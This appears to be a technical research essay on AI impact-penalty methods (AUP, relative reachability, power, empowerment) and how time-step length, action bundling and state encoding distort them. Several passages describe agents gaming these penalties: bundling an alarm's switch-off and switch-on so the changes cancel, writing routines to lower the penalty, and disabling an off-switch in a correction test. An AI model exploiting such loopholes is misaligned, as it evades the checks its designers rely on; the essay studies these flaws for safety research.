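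A sum of penalties must also carry over from one plan to the next. Turner imagined an agent that expects 0.5 units of utility from pressing a button, at a penalty of 0.1 per press. It would never plan more than five presses. But if the presses keep failing and the agent makes a new plan each time, it can press forever, because the penalty starts again at zero with each plan. Turner fixed this by adding past penalties to every plan except doing nothing, until the end of a long period.

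Rules that allow no increase at all have the opposite problem. To protect his unit of impact, Turner proposed a prohibitive penalty for any action expected to increase it. A commenter expected this to rule out about half of all actions, which would be a serious problem when actions are few and small. Turner agreed this was a good point.

### Why the gap between acting and waiting shrinks

Baird (1993) noticed in *Advantage Updating* that the values of different actions get closer together as time steps get shorter. This happens because an action's value assumes that the agent behaves as well as possible from the next step on, so a wrong move that lasts only a hundredth of a second hardly matters.

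*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves that, in smoothly changing environments, action values contain no information about which action is better in the limit of continuous time. In a step of length δ, an action moves the state by an amount roughly proportional to δ. The values of the action and the no-op therefore each differ from the value of the state by an amount of order δ, so the difference between them vanishes as δ approaches zero.

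In this example, an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches a button five metres away. The robot moves at one metre per second, the discount is 0.9 per second, and the robot spends one second walking away from the button. Pausing for δ seconds would delay its arrival by δ seconds, while stepping away for δ seconds would delay it by 2δ seconds. The middle columns show the one-step AUP penalties. The last column shows the average penalty for a harmless second if every estimated value had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01.

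| Step length | Penalty per step | Total for one second | Harmless second, with errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 s | 0.0061 | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 s | 0.00062 | 0.059 | 1.13 |

As the steps get shorter, the total penalty converges if the values are exact but not if they are estimated. AUP takes the absolute value of each difference, so estimation errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. At the shortest step length, the robot's penalty for a harmless second is almost 20 times the correct penalty for walking away. Shortening the steps to make the agent more careful may therefore make it stop acting altogether.

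Baird's remedy was to learn the difference itself, divided by the step length. This quantity, the advantage, is

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − max Q(s, b)) / δ

where the maximum is over all actions b. It doesn't shrink with δ. In Baird's simulations, a controller had to bring a point on a line to zero without pushing too hard. With noise or short steps, the new method learned more than 100,000 times faster than ordinary Q-learning.

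AUP could use the same remedy. The difference between an action's advantage and the no-op's is a penalty per second, which the designer multiplies by δ before adding up the steps. Errors in the advantages then shrink along with the step.

Some penalties, such as the one for smashing a vase, don't shrink. If the robot's hand is about to touch the vase, even a very short movement can decide whether it falls. Tallec and colleagues note that their proofs assume a smooth value function, and that single actions can keep a large effect where the value function jumps. With short steps, the penalty for the vase is therefore concentrated in the step that decides whether it falls, where a per-step limit can catch it, while the penalty for draining the tank is spread over thousands of steps.

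A designer who cares about risk might compare the distributions of returns after an action and after the no-op, instead of just their averages. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) prove in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that in some random environments the distance between these distributions shrinks only with the square root of the step length. If steps become 100 times shorter, the difference in averages falls by a factor of 100, so its sum over all the steps in a second stays about the same, but the distance between distributions falls by a factor of only 10, so its sum grows tenfold. Dividing by the step length, as Baird did, would then overcorrect.

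The random-action baseline also depends on the step length. A robot that chooses "left" or "right" at random every second, at one metre per second, typically ends up about ten metres from its starting point after 100 seconds. If it chooses every hundredth of a second, the typical distance is one metre, so it rarely reaches a vase five metres away and h has little chance to learn that vases break. Tallec and colleagues prove a related result, that random actions mixed into a fixed policy average out when the steps are very short. They recommend random disturbances that persist for a fixed length of time.

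### What to rescale

When each one-second step becomes ten shorter ones, several settings of AUP have to change.

| Setting | One-second steps | Tenth-of-a-second steps | Effect of leaving it unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount per step | 0.9 | 0.9895 | A reward five seconds away counts 0.005 instead of 0.59 |
| Reward per step for a lasting condition | 1 | 0.1 | The agent earns ten times as much per second |
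| Limit on the penalty per step | 0.5 | 0.05 | Gradual changes pass more easily |
| Length of no-op rollouts | 9 steps | 90 steps | The comparison misses everything after 0.9 seconds |

The changes to discount and reward follow the rules of Tallec and colleagues, who replace γ with γ^δ and multiply the reward rate by δ. If the discount is not corrected, the agent becomes more short-sighted as the steps get shorter, and it may also become reluctant to move. Turner and colleagues found that low discount factors led to a large penalty on movement, because the auxiliary values then depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. If each step were divided into ten and their default discount of 0.996 per step were kept, the discount per original step would be 0.961. Their experiments varied the discount factor, β and the number of auxiliary goals, but not the length of a step.

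When a step is cut into ten, whether β must change depends on how the task reward and the penalty are scaled. If both shrink with the step, β can stay the same. If the designer forgets to reduce a task reward of 1 per step, the reward per second rises tenfold and β must rise tenfold to match. If the penalty is measured in units set by a mild action that lasts one step, the unit shrinks too, so the scaled penalties for a second of behaviour add up to ten times as much and β must fall to a tenth. Turner avoided this second problem in 2018 by tying the unit to a fixed result, one paperclip.

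When time steps are made shorter, no-op rollouts, the stretches of inaction that designers simulate to reveal delayed effects, need more steps to cover the same length of time. In the Correction test, rollouts up to step nine were long enough to show an off-switch that took effect after two steps. If each step is cut into ten, the switch takes effect at step 20. Nine-step rollouts would then end too early, and the full version of AUP would probably disable the switch, as the model-free version did.

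Longer rollouts don't help with actions that depend on a follow-up. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump, where the agent takes off in the rollout but can't prepare its landing. Suppose an intact robot has an attainable utility of 10 and a fallen one has 0. If "jump" is a single action that includes the landing, the penalty is 0. If take-off and landing are separate actions, take-off gets a penalty of 10 for the fall that would follow, and landing gets another 10 for preventing the fall.

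Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent following its own policy after the action, rather than doing nothing. That would remove the penalty for the jump, but it would also remove the safeguard Turner intended against plans that would do great damage if someone switched the agent off halfway. A penalty on take-off makes sense for a robot that may lose power in mid-air.

### Bundling several acts into one

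Soon after Turner published AUP, a commenter described the reverse of time refinement, in which the agent submits three actions at once and then receives the next three observations. If the first action dangerously lowers attainable utility and the third dangerously raises it, the two changes can cancel, leaving no penalty.

Turner replied that impact accumulates along the agent's path, that long actions therefore approximate this impact poorly, and that real-world actions are probably fine-grained enough. The commenter accepted that short actions would avoid the problem. But any argument that AUP is safe has to state short actions as an assumption, which Turner's did not. The penalty by itself gives no protection against an agent whose designer has given it long actions.

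The problem is worse if the agent can create its own bundles. Suppose a robot switches off an alarm, carries a box through the door and switches the alarm back on. The two changes to the alarm each add 1 to the penalty if these are three separate actions, but add nothing if they are a single action. The robot therefore has a reason to write a routine that does all three, because this lowers its penalty without changing what it does.

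Engineers also have practical reasons to use longer actions. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) points out that training becomes infeasible as time steps shrink if the agent must choose an action at every step, because the number of decisions grows without limit. Its solution is a form of action repetition, in which the agent repeats the same action for a while. This is safer than bundling arbitrary actions together, because changes that all go in one direction add up instead of canceling out. But the effects of a repeated action can still cancel, as when a car steers left for a full circle and ends up where it began.

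A designer can separate how often the agent decides from how often the penalty is calculated. Turner already treats the two as separate in his argument. For example, the designer could calculate the penalty every tenth of a second by comparing "stop here" with "continue", even in the middle of a routine. Bundling decisions would then leave the total penalty unchanged, although someone would still have to choose the interval.

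The alternative is to compare the whole plan with doing nothing and count only the net change. This makes the penalty depend less on how the plan is divided, but Turner rejected it because the agent would be inconsistent over time. Before the walk, planning to come back reduces the expected penalty from d to 0. At the far end, a new comparison gives coming back a penalty of d, so the robot may decide to stay. Counting only net changes also brings back the incentive to undo useful work, as when the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back on the belt.

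### Tokens, tool calls and scripts

For a language-model agent, one action may be a token (a word or part of a word), a tool call, or a script that makes hundreds of calls. Suppose an agent replaces a website's customer table by deleting the old one and loading a new one. One simple measure of impact is the share of customers the website could still find if the agent stopped after a given action.

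| Action unit | Changes that the penalty counts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole script | From 1 to 1 | 0 |
| Tool call | From 1 to 0, then from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Token, with unfinished calls discarded | The same two changes, each at the token that completes a call | 2 |

Going from tool calls to tokens changes nothing here if the agent is assumed to stop after each token, because an unfinished command has no effect. If the designer instead follows the suggestion by Lindner and colleagues and lets the agent continue as usual, every token can change the forecast. Suppose the probability that the table gets deleted goes from 0.1 to 0.6, then to 0.3 and finally to 1 as the agent writes the command. The changes add up to 1.5, while the net change is 0.9. A limit of 0.8 per action would stop the tool call but none of the tokens.

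Discounting per token causes a further problem. With a discount of 0.99 per token, one 200-token call multiplies later rewards by 0.13, and rewards ten calls away count for almost nothing. A discount of about 0.99995 per token would restore 0.99 per call, but only for calls of that length. An agent that used more tokens per call would discount the same future more heavily.

Error rates also depend on what counts as one action. Overman and Bayati replace the fixed β with one that adjusts during operation, and they guarantee a limit on the violation rate. A 1% limit would allow two violations in a run of 200 tool calls. If that run contained 40,000 tokens and each token counted as an action, the same limit would allow 400 violations.

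Training often treats a whole run as one unit. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, negative examples for agents have mostly been entire failed trajectories, which one method marks as failures and another pairs with successes. If the test for failure checks only the final state, the agent that deletes and reloads the table passes, even though customers couldn't log in for an hour. A designer who wants to penalize that outage has to check the states during the run.

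A reasonable choice is to calculate the penalty whenever something outside the agent changes, such as when a file is saved, a message is sent or a database accepts an update. These events set the time steps, as the fixed clock does for a robot. This choice also handles database transactions correctly. Many databases can group a deletion and a reload into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. If the agent stops halfway, the old table is still there, so the penalty is 0 at every point. Without a transaction, the same two commands get a penalty of 2. The difference is justified because customers could find the table missing only in the second case.

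This approach requires observing the changes, which may be hard. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that existing impact measures suit simple environments such as gridworlds, but are difficult to apply to advanced agents in open-ended settings because they require observing states. A script that runs on someone else's server may report only its final result, and a penalty can then be based only on the net change.

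Designers can measure how much the choice of unit matters for a particular agent by recording its runs on a set of tasks, replaying them in a copy of the environment, and adding up the penalty by token, tool call and script. Tasks with temporary changes, such as replacing a table or lifting a permission for a few minutes, should show the largest differences. A β tuned on tool calls may be far too low for an agent that works in scripts, and no β is high enough for purely temporary changes, because the penalty it multiplies is zero.

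## Reachability and random goals: safe from duplicate actions, exposed to how states are counted

Relative reachability does without auxiliary goals. The designer goes through every state in the description and measures how much harder the agent's action has made it to get there. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᵣᴺ that any policy can achieve

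where N is the number of steps from x to y and γᵣ is a discount factor used only for reachability. A run that never gets to y contributes 0. If γᵣ is 1, the number of steps doesn't matter, and R is the highest probability of ever getting to y. The deviation measure is the average loss over all states x:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

where s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states. Gains in reachability count as zero.

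### Duplicates, nested menus and the discount

Duplicate actions don't change R. The reachability of y from itself is 1, and from any other state x it is

R(x; y) = γᵣ · max over actions a of Σ P(z | x, a) · R(z; y)

where the sum runs over next states z. As with AUP, a second copy of an action leaves the maximum unchanged, provided the values are exact. In the experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent at first treated all states as unreachable from one another and added paths as it found them. Duplicates would have changed how soon it found each path, but not which paths exist.

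Nested menus don't change a penalty based on undiscounted reachability, though counting the states they add can change it. Suppose the vase can be on the table, in the gripper or in pieces. Leaving it alone keeps all three states within reach and knocking it over leaves only the pieces, so knocking has a penalty of 2/3. If the robot must first choose "touch" and then "lift" or "knock", it can still reach the same three states. But the nested menu adds a fourth, in which the robot has only chosen "touch". If the menu no longer offers "touch" once the vase is broken, knocking puts three of the four states out of reach and the penalty is 0.75. To keep it at 2/3, the designer has to leave the extra state out of the average.

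With a discount, each extra step also lowers a state's reachability. At γᵣ = 0.9, the flat menu gives knocking a penalty of (1 + 0.9)/3 = 0.63. If getting the vase into the gripper takes two choices instead of one, that outcome contributes 0.81 instead of 0.9, and the penalty falls to 0.60 even with the extra state left out. The effect grows with distance. At 0.99, the discount in the experiments, a state 100 steps away has a reachability of 0.37. If a two-stage menu doubles the number of steps, this falls to 0.13, so losing access to distant states adds much less to the penalty. Applying the discount per second rather than per choice avoids this.

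### Counting the states a broken vase puts out of reach

The penalty is more sensitive to how states are counted, because it averages over them. Suppose a robot can stand in two positions and a vase is either intact or broken, which makes four states. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact, but only two once it is broken. With γᵣ = 1, the penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

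If we add a lamp that the robot can switch on and off, there are eight states. Breaking the vase puts four of them out of reach, so the penalty is still 0.5.

Suppose the engineer instead records which of nine ways the intact vase is facing, and the robot can turn it. There are now 18 states with an intact vase and still two with a broken one, so the penalty for breaking it is 18/20, or 0.9. If the engineer records nine arrangements of the broken pieces instead, and the robot can push them around, only two of the 20 states have an intact vase, and the penalty is 0.1.

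In each case the penalty is the share of listed states in which the vase is intact. An even refinement, which splits every state into the same number of versions, doesn't change this share, but an uneven one can. The result of weighting states equally therefore depends on how the states are listed, just as the result of weighting the factory's cubes equally depended on whether they were measured by length or by volume.

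The robot must also be able to reach every version of a state whenever it could reach the original. If it can't turn the vase, 16 of the 18 states with an intact vase are out of reach from the start. Breaking the vase then makes only the other two unreachable, so the penalty is 0.1 instead of 0.9.

Uneven refinement can also change the order of the penalties. A different β can't correct this, although it would compensate if every penalty changed by the same factor. Suppose the robot can get past a vase and a polished table quickly only by breaking the vase or scratching the table. If the description has nine versions of the intact vase and one version of everything else, breaking the vase has a penalty of 0.9 and scratching the table 0.5. If it has nine versions of the unscratched table instead, the penalties are swapped, so the robot damages whichever object the engineer described in less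 detail.

Even for identical objects, the penalty depends on whether states track each object or only the number broken. If each state specifies which of a hundred vases are broken, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. The second vase adds 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the total for all hundred is just under 1, or about twice the penalty for the first. If a state specifies only how many vases are broken, there are 101 states and each broken vase adds 1/101. Tracking each object is dangerous when a robot's job includes some breakage, because after it has cracked three eggs for an omelette, every later accident has an eighth of its normal penalty.

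If one action makes unreachable all the states that another action does, plus some others, it gets a larger penalty whatever positive weights the states have. For example, breaking the vase and scratching the table always gets a larger penalty than only breaking the vase.

### What counting achieved in the gridworlds

The simplest alternative, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability, measures only how hard it has become to return to the baseline state. It requires no average over states, but it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible step. Once an agent has broken one of 100 vases, breaking the rest adds no penalty.

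Their Box gridworld tests for this problem. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it down into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The push to the right isn't fully reversible either, because the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box after pushing it back. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both pushes, and the agent takes the shorter route. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more, because that push makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable.

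The other two gridworlds were the conveyor belts with the sushi and the vase. In all three the agent earned 50 for completing its task. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with each penalty and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. The table lists the gridworlds in which each penalty on losses led to the unwanted behaviour:

| Baseline | Unreachability, discounted | Relative reachability, discounted | Relative reachability, undiscounted |
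| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | Box | Sushi | Sushi |
| Never having acted | Vase, Box | Vase | none |
| No-op at this step | Box | none | none |

Unreachability passed the Sushi test with the starting state as the baseline only because the agent could never restore that state, so the penalty was always 1 and didn't affect its choices. In the Vase gridworld, undiscounted relative reachability passed with "never having acted" as the baseline because taking the vase off the belt is reversible. The agent got no penalty for the rescue, so it had no reason to put the vase back.

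These results show how well each penalty can do under favourable conditions. The experimenters chose each penalty's β by finding the value that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which wouldn't be available in a real deployment. They also used a perfect model to compute what the no-op would do. They didn't vary the list of states.

Because people value some states much more than others, Krakovna and colleagues proposed giving each state a weight, which an agent could learn from human feedback. In the vase example, giving each of the nine orientations a ninth of the weight of an ordinary state brings the penalty for breaking the vase back to 0.5. But somebody first has to decide that the nine orientations are versions of one outcome. Krakovna and colleagues also suggested averaging over a set of representative states, since comparing all pairs is infeasible in anything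 much larger than a gridworld, but the choice of representatives then determines most of the weighting.

### Future tasks

Why should an agent preserve access to states at all? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that people may want it to do something else afterwards, such as putting flowers in the vase. Their agent gets a bonus for being able to carry out an unknown next task:

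bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach state i, and Vᵢ(s) is how well the agent could reach i from s, discounted for the number of steps. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the paper, every state is equally likely to be the next goal, so F(i) = 1/|S|. In the special case where the only possible next task is to return to the starting state, the agent is rewarded only for being able to return there.

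The bonus alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. If the world is about to change from one state to another and the agent can prevent it, the agent gains by doing so unless the new state is at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as the old one to be the next goal. At γ = 0.99, that means 100 times as likely. If the two states are equally likely to be the next goal, the agent always gains by preventing the change.

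Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The main agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal, so it gains nothing from preserving tasks that would have become impossible anyway. If the environment is deterministic, this gives the main agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

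The new version therefore has the same problem with uneven refinement, but its assumption is easier to see. With nine orientations of the intact vase, F puts 90% of its probability on future tasks that require the vase to face a particular way. Nobody would forecast the owner's wishes that way. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of F open and suggested learning it from human feedback.

They tested the idea on Sushi, Box, a vase on the shortest path, and a version of Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes. In Sokoban with two boxes, an ordinary agent caused two side effects per episode, and so did an agent rewarded for reversibility, since collecting a coin is already irreversible. An agent with an exact version of the future-task bonus caused none. A version that estimated the bonus with a small neural network averaged 0.53 side effects. With three boxes, the exact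 method ran out of memory and the network version averaged 1.04. In Sushi, adding the baseline policy reduced the network version's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode.

The network version also brings back some dependence on the action list. It draws its future tasks from a store of 100 states the agent has encountered, and any new state the agent meets has a 1% chance of replacing a stored one. States the agent visits often are therefore more likely to be in the store, and duplicate actions change which states an exploring agent visits.

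### Random auxiliary goals

AUP's penalty doesn't depend on how states are counted if the designer defines the goals as outcomes that matter. The goal "vase whole" is just as achievable whether or not the description includes the vase's orientation, so knocking the vase in the earlier example still has a penalty of 20.

The 2019 experiments used random goals instead, each giving every state an independent reward between 0 and 1. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls it surprising that these goals made agents conservative yet still effective, since the goals contain no information about what the designer wants. He also reports success with AUP in larger environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead according to simple rules.

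With random goals, the number of states matters again. Suppose each end state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the agent can choose the best of n end states and stay there. All n rewards are below x with probability xⁿ, so the highest reward has an expected value of n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one state and 2/3 for two. If an engineer splits a single end state into k versions and the agent can choose among them, the expected highest reward rises from 1/2 to k/(k + 1), which is 0.9 for nine versions.

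We can now compare relative reachability with AUP on the robot and the vase. Assume that the AUP agent is so patient that only the best state it can settle in matters. Its average penalty for breaking the vase is then the drop in the expected highest reward, per time step:

| Description | States within reach, before → after | Relative reachability | AUP with random goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
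| Two positions, vase intact or broken | 4 → 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| The same with a lamp | 8 → 4 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| The same with ten lamps | 4,096 → 2,048 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Nine orientations of the intact vase | 20 → 2 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
| Nine arrangements of the pieces | 20 → 18 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

Random goals do worse than relative reachability here, because even refinement changes the penalty. With ten lamps there are so many states that a random goal almost always gives some state with a broken vase a reward close to 1, so losing the intact vase hardly matters. β would have to be about 550 times as large to compensate. In a realistic description, with details such as the position of every speck of dust, this penalty for breaking a vase would be close to zero. The gridworlds used for AUP had few states, so they couldn't reveal the problem.

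### Turner's measure of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use random goals to define how much power an agent has in a state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · the average of V(s) − R(s) over random reward functions R

V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being there, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. With independent uniform rewards, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state where the agent can either stay forever or move to a second state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

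If the dead end is really nine end states and the agent can choose among them, the dead end's power rises to 9/10 and most goals favour going there. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power depends on the distribution of rewards; for example, a distribution that rewards only the dead end gives it the most power. They therefore prove that a state with more options has at least as much power under most ways of swapping rewards between states, but they take the list of states as given.

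A reader, ofer, objected that this list can be arbitrary. Suppose a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the state includes the blog's content. Then no two histories lead to the same state. The map of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and all states have equal power.

Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the agent's design and its environment determine the model. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends when a ghost catches the player. How many terminal states this "game over" counts as depends on how the agent encodes what it observes, and anyone can check that it is not "5 googolplex different terminal states". If it were, most goals would favour getting caught.

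A commenter on the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* replied that choosing the encoding is itself the subjective step. Turner didn't claim that only one encoding is right. To predict what an agent will do, he would apply the theorems to each combination of an encoding its builders might use and a goal they might give it. He thought it plausible that the encoding rarely makes much difference in practice, but he didn't assert it.

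This reply works well for predicting the behaviour of an agent whose design is known, but it helps less with an impact penalty. If a better camera lets the robot see which way the vase is facing, its encoding really does gain nine orientations. The penalty for breaking the vase then rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the vase is worth no more to its owner.

Language-model agents make the problem worse, because their state is often the whole transcript so far. In ofer's example, a sales chatbot's state is all the text written so far, and Turner agreed that power is then equal everywhere. Relative reachability also fails in this setting, because an agent can never return to an earlier transcript or move to one with a different beginning. Every action other than the no-op therefore makes the same transcripts unreachable, namely all those the agent could have reached after the no-op, so asking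 the user a question gets exactly the same penalty as deleting the user's files. A useful version would have to measure reachability over the files, messages and accounts that the agent can change.

### States or goals?

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued that the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure, and that impact is a change in what people can achieve. In a comment on the post, Kaj Sotala gave the example of a pile of money on the moon. Moving it to Alpha Centauri changes the state of the world enormously, but nobody could spend it in either place.

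This is a good reason to merge the two states, but random goals don't merge them, since "money on the moon" and "money at Alpha Centauri" each get their own random reward. Goals that people have would merge them, though another commenter worried that an AI would then need a detailed understanding of human values. A third replied that auxiliary goals can probably tolerate more error than a main goal, because AUP had protected the correct goal even when that goal wasn't in the auxiliary set.

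The commenter johnswentworth pointed out that goals also depend on a description, because they refer to things in someone's model of the world, and those things may not exist. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may want them to be happy, and it's unclear which real actions would preserve that person's ability to make the ghosts happy.

### What follows from not knowing an agent's goals

Philosophers have used random goals to ask whether AI agents would seek power regardless of what they want. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigns each possible world a random number for how well it would satisfy Sia's desires. The numbers are independent, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Given any two acts, each is then equally likely to be the better one.

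With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to be the best. If the random numbers follow the same normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected value is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the worlds it might lead to. An act with a more certain outcome has a wider spread, so it is more often the best act and more often the worst.

How much an act leaves to chance depends on how finely we divide the worlds. If leaving, lifting and knocking the vase each lead to one world, each is the best act with probability 1/3. If we distinguish eight equally likely patterns in which the vase might shatter, the spread for knocking falls to about a third of the spread for the other acts, and its probability of being best falls to 27%. That probability can't fall below 25%, however many patterns we add, because Gallow proves that if the worlds include which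 act Sia chose, each of n acts is best with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

If the robot can choose the pattern, the same detail has the opposite effect. Eight of its ten acts then break the vase, so the best act breaks it with probability 80%. Gallow finds this kind of bias towards choices that leave more choices open. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, a different one each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize with probability 1/5, since each is equally likely to be her favourite. If the first prize comes in nine colours and she can choose one, the probability that she takes it rises to 9/13, or 69%.

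In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes less about the random goals. Swapping the values of two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, every range of values must be possible, and the agent must almost certainly care about some outcomes more than others. If one position offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. This result doesn't require counting outcomes. It corresponds to the comparison above in which one action puts out of reach everything another does and more.

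Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what such agents choose in these cases. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest gets a satisfactory result with probability 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants one particular outcome gets it with probability 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second. Both kinds of agent are consistent with the assumption that we know nothing about which outcomes an agent values.

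Tarsney's assumptions also apply to a fixed set of outcomes. Treating ten detailed outcomes alike is a different assumption from treating two broad ones alike, so the list of outcomes has to be chosen before the theorem can be applied. A designer who wants AUP with "neutral" random goals has to choose both the list and the distribution of rewards over it.

### Weighting goals by program length

The 2018 version of AUP included every goal that a computer program can calculate. It gave goal u a weight of 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length in bits of the shortest program for u. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple goals count most.

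These weights reduce the effect of splitting states. Specifying one of nine orientations takes about 3.2 extra bits, so "vase whole and facing north-east" has roughly a ninth of the weight of "vase whole". All nine such goals together have about as much weight as "vase whole" alone. If the only other goal is "vase in pieces", with the same weight as "vase whole", then goals that need an intact vase have two-thirds of the total weight. They would have 90% if each of the nine orientations and the single broken state counted equally.

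Duplicate actions are a small exception. The 2018 goals apply to histories of actions and observations, so a program can reward the label "knock with the right hand". Two copies of an action then have slightly different values for some goals, though goals with longer programs get less weight.

Program length also depends on the programming language. If a translator from one language to another takes c bits, then any program in the first can be rewritten in the second with at most c extra bits. Changing the language can therefore change a goal's weight by at most a fixed factor, 2ᶜ in one direction and a similar factor in the other. That factor is about 10³⁰ for a translator of only 100 bits, so the result doesn't show that the choice of language matters little, though people often cite it for that. Since the factor can differ from goal to goal, two languages within this limit can lead to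 opposite rankings of the same two actions. Ordinary languages probably differ far less, but this is hard to check because no program can compute the shortest length for every goal.

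## Empowerment: testing the charge that it depends on the action encoding

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has, without using auxiliary goals or an average over states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a quantity for artificial creatures to maximize, on the principle that keeping one's options open is good. Safety researchers have considered penalizing it instead. Turner and colleagues dismissed that idea in 2019 because they thought empowerment was too sensitive to how the actions are encoded. Adding duplicate actions does not change empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues define it, but it does change the results of several methods for estimating it.

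### Control as a communication channel

Klyubin and colleagues treat acting as sending a message. The agent chooses a sequence of n actions, A, and its sensor receives an observation, S, n steps later. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the entropy of the observation, −Σ p log₂ p, and H(S | A) is the average entropy that remains once we know what the agent did. The difference is the number of bits the observation carries about the actions. It depends on p(A), the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. Empowerment is the largest value that any such distribution can achieve:

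E = max over p(A) of I(A; S)

Information theory calls this maximum the capacity of the channel from A to S.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that, without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. With noise, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can compute empowerment. A robot that can leave, lift or knock over a vase has three possible results, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Once the vase is in pieces, every action has the same result and empowerment is 0.

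In Klyubin and colleagues' first example, an agent on an endless grid can step in four directions or stay put. In five steps it can carry out 3,125 sequences of actions but reach only 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. Most of the sequences end in the same cell as some other sequence, and these duplicates don't increase empowerment.

### A penalty on influence

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing empowerment to keep an agent out of positions where it could easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should leave its water outside a room of delicate electronics, even if it doesn't plan to clean there.

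"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why penalizing empowerment wouldn't work as it stood. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls its environment, which can differ greatly from how much the agent affects it. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can either press it or not. If somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, empowerment is at its maximum, even though the agent may have hardly any impact.

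Their last objection was that an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later. In the example above, a penalty proportional to remaining empowerment is 1.585β if the robot leaves or lifts the vase and 0 if it knocks the vase over, so the robot avoids the penalty by knocking it over.

### Looking for Turner's argument

Turner and colleagues make the charge in a single sentence of the AUP paper, calling empowerment "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". They give no argument or example. A year earlier, in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), Turner had written only that impact "isn't quite about information-theoretic empowerment".

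The AUP paper became a chapter of Turner's 2022 dissertation, where the sentence instead describes empowerment as "discontinuously sensitive to the arbitrary choice of horizon". The horizon is the number of steps n. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* supports this version. Turner doesn't appear to have published an argument for the original claim.

In the appendix, Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary and ignores the agent's discount factor. They also show an environment in which empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd. The same happens in a corridor of three squares if the robot starts in the middle and has to move to a neighbouring square at every step. After an odd number of steps it can be at either end, so empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it must be back in the middle, so empowerment is 0 bits. Empowerment therefore does not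 converge as n grows. Adding a "stay" action fixes this case, because the robot can then reach all three squares at any horizon.

Another of their examples compares two environments with equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. In both, a robot picks black or white at the first step and ends up at red or blue at the second. There are two possible paths if the first choice determines the second result, and four if the robot can choose freely both times. Empowerment is 1 bit at either horizon in both cases, because it only counts the possible results at step n. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the information in whole paths might fix this, which would give 1 bit for the first environment and 2 bits for the second.

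### Duplicate actions leave the capacity unchanged

Suppose an engineer renames some actions and lists others several times. Each new name refers to one old action and gives exactly the same distribution over observations as that action did, and every old action still has at least one name.

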